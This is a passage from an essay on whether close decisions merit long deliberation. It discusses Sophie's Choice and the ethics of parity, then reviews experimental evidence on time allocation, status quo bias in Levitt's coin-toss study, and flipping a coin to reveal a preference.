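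Another reader distinguished between wanting two things about equally and being desperate not to give up either. In the second case, the reader suggested trying to combine them, such as by being both a scientist and a florist, even if progress in each is slower. This is worth trying with the job and the relationship, but there is no way to combine having a child with not having one.

Readers also discussed *Sophie's Choice*, William Styron's 1979 novel. A guard at a Nazi concentration camp forces Sophie to choose which of her two children will live, and both will die if she refuses. Refusing is much worse than choosing either child, but choosing one child may well be no better than choosing the other. One reader thought Yudkowsky's point therefore holds, since nobody would condemn Sophie for choosing one child and not the other.

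That is correct about the gap in value between the options, but it is plainly wrong to say that the choice matters little. Sophie is distressed because both outcomes are terrible, and she would be no less distressed if she knew they were equally bad. The philosopher Joshua Gert, in comments that Boot reports, made the general point that it can matter a great deal which of two equally valuable things a person chooses, because the things themselves differ. Each child is irreplaceable, so saving one does not make up for losing the other.

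Flipping a coin also seems better here than it does for choosing a career. To choose for a reason, Sophie would have to rank her children, and committing herself to some quality that one of them has would be even worse. Chang's account doesn't require this, because it is about options that are each better in some respect, and she would allow a random pick between equal options. A coin flip might spare Sophie a little of the burden of having chosen, but it wouldn't reduce the loss.

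### Are ethicists wasting their time?

Doctors and ethicists face a similar problem when they decide whether to continue life support for an extremely ill child. The Oxford Uehiro Centre post asks whether long deliberation about such cases is a waste of time, and uses Chang's account to defend deliberating. The values at stake include relieving suffering, supporting life, respecting the parents' rights and trusting medical expertise. Even if neither decision is better, people who deliberate and then choose acknowledge these values and commit themselves to caring about some more than others, which they would not do by flipping a coin.

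The defence works less well for a hospital than for an individual. Someone who commits to music helps to decide what kind of person they will be, and mostly lives with the result themselves. A hospital committee decides for a child, and its members may disagree about which value to put first. Boot argues that an arbitrary choice is harder to accept in collective decisions because the group usually has no shared will for it to express.

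Ethicists have a better defence that does not depend on parity. Like anyone else, they first have to find out whether a choice is close, and a case that seems balanced may be decided by how much pain the child is in or what the treatment can still achieve. They may also owe the parents an explanation of how they reached the decision, and a coin flip could not provide one.

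## How people handle close choices

People need some time to find out that a choice is close, so slow decisions alone do not prove that they waste time. An experiment has to show that they would have done better spending that time on something else. Whether choices that feel tied really are tied is a separate question. The best evidence on it comes from people who flipped a coin to decide whether to leave a job or a partner.

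### Time spent on close choices

In *The allocation of time in decision-making* (2009), Chabris, Laibson and colleagues measured how long people took to make 27 choices between two rewards that would arrive at different times. They modelled people as starting with rough estimates of value, improving them by thinking, and dividing their time as well as possible, which predicts faster decisions when one reward is much better than the other. The model accounted for 54 per cent of the variation in average decision time. This result is consistent with people using their time sensibly, but people who spent far too long on every close choice would also decide those more slowly than clear ones.

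Oud and colleagues (2016), in *Irrational time allocation in decision-making*, tested more directly whether people waste time on close choices. In their experiments, the hardest choices had the least at stake, and the incentives favoured spending time on choices with more at stake. Participants did not respond to the incentives and spent too long on the close choices. They used their time better when the experimenters cut off decisions that were taking too long. Krajbich, Oud and Fehr (2014), in *Benefits of Neuroeconomic Modeling*, had already reported that people consistently spend too much time on choices where they are close to indifferent, and that a simple intervention left them better off.

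The time limit is the most persuasive part of this evidence. It only removes options, so people who were already dividing their time well could not have gained from it.

Suppose a diner's impression of the difference between two dishes has a random error of 4 points after one second of thought and 2 points after four seconds. If the dishes actually differ by 1 point, the three extra seconds reduce the chance of picking the worse one from 40 to 31 per cent, an average gain of 0.09 points. If they differ by 4 points, the chance falls from 16 to 2 per cent and the average gain is 0.54 points, about six times as much. Since choices that stay unsettled tend to be close ones, a fixed time limit mostly cuts short choices where more thought would gain little.

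Hausfeld and Resnjanskij (2018), in *Risky Decisions and the Opportunity Cost of Time*, dispute that slow decisions on small matters are a sign of irrationality. Their laboratory experiment varied how much participants could gain by using their time for something else. Participants made more errors when their time was worth more, which is consistent with sensibly settling for a less accurate decision. This is a good reply to anyone who infers waste from slow decisions alone, but a weaker reply to the finding that people who had been free to stop whenever they liked did better with a cut-off.

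Part of the disagreement is about what makes a task difficult. In *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics*, Spiliopoulos and Ortmann (2017) describe an experiment by Gabaix and colleagues in which participants had a single time limit for a whole set of tasks. Participants gave more time to the more difficult tasks, which Spiliopoulos and Ortmann count as evidence of efficiency. This would be efficient if those tasks were complicated and offered a lot to gain, but wasteful if they were difficult only because the options were nearly equal.

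Hurrying does not always make choices worse. In a small experiment in *Decision making: rational or hedonic?*, participants rated items for pleasantness and later chose between them. Those told to decide quickly picked the item they had rated more pleasant 42.8 times out of 50 on average, compared with 40.0 for those who could take their time. This slightly supports Yudkowsky's warning that extra thought can lead people away from what they want, although the slower group may have had good reasons to care about something other than pleasure.

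None of this shows that people spend too long choosing a house or a career. Dzionara and Witzig (2024) note in *Behavioral Time Choices in Speed-Accuracy Trade-offs* that most research on how people trade speed for accuracy uses perception and movement tasks, and that little research examines more deliberate economic decisions.

### Do ties make people choose badly?

A tie might also do harm by confusing people about the rest of the decision. *Six of one, half dozen of the other* (James, Hunt and Clarke, 2022) tested this by asking participants to throw a beanbag into one of two hoops. They had to choose where to stand before they learned which hoop was the target. The best place is midway between the hoops when they are close together and beside one of them when they are far apart. In earlier experiments most people had ignored the distance, and the researchers suspected that the arbitrary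 choice between two identical hoops was distracting them.

The researchers therefore made one hoop smaller to give the 21 participants a reason to stand nearer to it. Participants moved slightly towards the smaller hoop but still did not adjust to the distance, so the tie had not caused their poor choices.

In another experiment, 20 people could remove the tie. Before each throw they divided 50p between the hoops, either as 25p each or as 40p and 10p. When the hoops were far apart, someone who stood beside the 40p hoop could expect about 20p, because it would be the target half the time. With an even split, they could expect about 12.5p. Participants still chose the even split on more than half of all trials, and on about 40 per cent of trials at the greatest distance. People evidently often accept ties, even when a tie costs them money. James and colleagues did not measure decision time,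 so their results do not show whether the ties slowed anyone down.

### Leaving a big decision to chance

Nobody can observe how the same person fares under both options, so it is hard to tell whether a choice that feels tied really is. But a researcher can compare two large groups of undecided people if chance pushes each group towards a different option. The economist Steven Levitt set up a website to do this in January 2013. *Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2020) reports the results.

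Visitors picked a decision they were struggling with, answered some questions and tossed a virtual coin. For most decisions, heads meant making a change within two months and tails meant keeping things as they were for two months. The site recorded 22,511 usable tosses in about a year, including 2,186 on whether to quit a job and 1,686 on whether to break up with a partner. Participants completed 13,935 follow-up surveys after two months and 8,159 after six. About 30 per cent of participants also named a friend or relative who could report on them independently.

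People followed the coin toss surprisingly often. Two months later, 63 per cent of actions matched it, compared with the roughly half expected by luck if the toss had no influence. People followed it less often on the ten decisions that outside raters had judged important, such as quitting a job, moving or having a child, but it still had some effect on those decisions.

Participants who made an important change were about one point happier at six months, on a 10-point scale, than those who did not. This alone proves little, because the two groups differed from the start. Those who changed were younger and less likely to be married, for example. Levitt therefore compared everyone who got heads with everyone who got tails, whatever they went on to do. Chance made these groups alike on average before the toss. Since only some people followed the coin, he then scaled up the difference between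 them:

Effect of a change = (average happiness after heads − average happiness after tails) ÷ (share who changed after heads − share who changed after tails)

For important decisions, getting heads raised the share of people who made a change within six months by 11.2 percentage points. Making a change raised happiness by an estimated 2.15 points, which implies that the heads group as a whole was only about 0.24 points happier than the tails group (0.112 × 2.15). The table gives Levitt's estimates, with standard errors in brackets.

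| | Important decisions | Less important decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that matched the coin at two months | 56% | 67% |
| Extra share who changed after heads, at six months | 11 points | 30 points |
| Effect of a change on happiness at two months | 0.55 (0.50) | −0.07 (0.12) |
| Effect of a change on happiness at six months | 2.15 (0.65) | −0.08 (0.19) |

The estimate of 2.15 is well above zero but imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.9 to 3.4. It applies only to people whose decision the coin changed, not to the larger number who would have done the same thing anyway.

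### What the coin tosses mean for the slogan

For the less important decisions, the results fit Yudkowsky's slogan. People who were unsure about a diet, a tattoo or a new hair colour ended up about equally happy either way.

The important decisions are a problem for Yudkowsky's argument. Even after a true tie, some people who quit their jobs will be glad and others sorry. But if people had judged their evidence soundly and the options were tied on it, the good and bad surprises should roughly cancel out over thousands of decisions. Instead, those who changed did better on average, which suggests that many people had underrated the change and that options that felt tied were predictably different.

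Levitt takes this as strong support for status quo bias, the tendency to keep things as they are even when a change would be at least as good. Other figures from the experiment fit this. At two months, half of the people who got heads, which meant change, had made the change, while three quarters of those who got tails had stayed as they were. Even among people who had been certain they would make the change, fewer than half did so within two months if they got tails. This reluctance had disappeared by six months, so people may partly have been delaying the change.

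Some of these people may well have been stuck until the coin got them moving, which would fit the post better. The experiment cannot show this, because everyone in the analysis tossed a coin and there was no group who kept deliberating. And if the benefit came just from having an answer, tails should have helped as much as heads. But tails arguably did not give an answer, because a person who stays in a job for two more months can keep wondering whether to leave. In that case, some of the gain from changing may be relief at having settled the question.

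The best advice depends on whether people facing close choices are mainly stuck or too cautious. If they are stuck, any quick method of deciding will do. If they are too cautious, flipping a coin is better than always keeping things as they are, but someone torn over an important decision would do even better to favour change. In that case, Yudkowsky's advice to quickly pick the option one already leans towards could go wrong, because a cautious person already leans against change.

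This finding may not hold for every big decision. The estimated gain in happiness after six months was 5.2 points for quitting a job and 2.7 for breaking up, but almost exactly zero for going back to school and slightly negative for having a child. All four figures are very uncertain. The job estimate is too large to take literally, since participants' average happiness was already about 7 out of 10, and it is based on a coin toss that changed the behaviour of only about 7 people in 100. People can also have good reasons to stay that a happiness score does not measure, such as a promise or a partner's welfare.

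### How far to trust the result

The participants were volunteers willing to consider tossing a coin over a major decision. They were mostly young, male and highly educated, and many already followed Freakonomics. Levitt accepts that such people probably obeyed the coin more than others would. It is less clear that relying on them would exaggerate the benefit of a change. If they were unusually bad at leaving hopeless situations, he would have expected large gains in happiness within two months, but those did not appear.

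Dropout is a more serious worry. Many participants did not complete the six-month survey, although 3,655 never received it because the study had ended. Reports from friends and relatives give some idea of who was missing. For important decisions, people who had followed the coin were about 7 percentage points more likely to answer at six months than those who had not. Levitt calculates that this difference could account for 25 to 30 per cent of the coin's apparent influence on behaviour.

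The happiness estimate would be badly wrong if happy people were especially likely to reply after heads and unhappy people after tails. He found no sign of this, but the six-month check included fewer than 500 people, too few to rule out a modest bias.

Participants might also have exaggerated how happy they were, to themselves or to the researcher. Their friends and relatives reported about the same difference in happiness between people who had made a change and people who had not, which is reassuring about that comparison. But there were too few of these reports to repeat the comparison that matters here, between people whose coin landed heads and people whose coin landed tails.

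### Tossing a coin to find out what you want

Some readers of Yudkowsky's post preferred a variant in which you flip a coin and see how you feel about the result. If you are disappointed, you take the other option. The coin reveals your preference, but you still make the decision.

Jaffé, Douneva and Greifeneder (2020), in *Solve the dilemma by spinning a penny?*, call a coin used in this way a "catalyst" rather than a "decider". They surveyed 461 members of a German research panel, of whom 210 had flipped a coin to make a decision. Among those 210, 82 per cent recalled having a feeling about the result at some time, and 65 per cent recalled suddenly knowing what they wanted. The last time they flipped a coin, 55 per cent followed it, 24 per cent did the opposite and 21 per cent did not decide at all.

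People may be more likely to remember the times when the trick worked, so in two further studies the researchers asked people to describe a difficult decision they were facing and showed some of them a virtual coin flip. Of the 283 people who saw the coin across both studies, about 51 per cent felt satisfied or relieved at the result, 21 per cent felt disappointed and 28 per cent felt indifferent. Most people therefore reported some reaction, but they had to choose from four answers, three of which were feelings.

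The people who were pleased or disappointed by the coin's result did not necessarily all have a hidden preference. A fair coin lands on the option a person secretly wants only half the time, so hidden preferences should produce about as much disappointment as pleasure, but pleasure was more than twice as common. Some people were probably glad to have any answer, and others may have quickly talked themselves into liking the one they got. Disappointment therefore looks like the more useful signal of a hidden preference, though it can mislead someone who hates giving up either option and would have been just as disappointed by the opposite result. About 16 per cent of those who saw the coin wanted to flip it again.

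Many people do not want a coin's help with a decision, even when told that the decision remains theirs. This was true of 57 per cent of the Swiss students in one study and 71 per cent of the broader German sample in another. The students were more reluctant when the decision affected other people (71 per cent) than when it affected only themselves (45 per cent). In a third study, participants put their chance of using a coin at 32 per cent for imaginary choices, such as between films or hotels, but their chance of using any random method for a real decision of their own at only 17 per cent.

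Jaffé and colleagues suggest that people want to be able to justify their choices. They cite the philosopher Jon Elster's view that people are so attached to reasons that they will go to extra trouble to find them when a lottery would do. This may be one reason people waste time on close choices.

The studies measured how people reacted to the coin, not whether those who acted on their reactions chose well. A feeling is useful evidence about which of two meals someone would enjoy, but much weaker evidence about which of two degrees would suit them, because it cannot supply facts they do not have. The coin may also lead people to stop looking for those facts too early. In earlier experiments that Jaffé and colleagues describe, people who had seen a coin's suggestion wanted less information before making a final decision.

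Status quo bias can also affect how people react to the coin flip. Someone who is relieved when the coin lands on keeping their job may prefer the job, or may just be relieved not to have to resign. Levitt's results suggest that the second kind of relief poorly predicts how the person will feel in six months.
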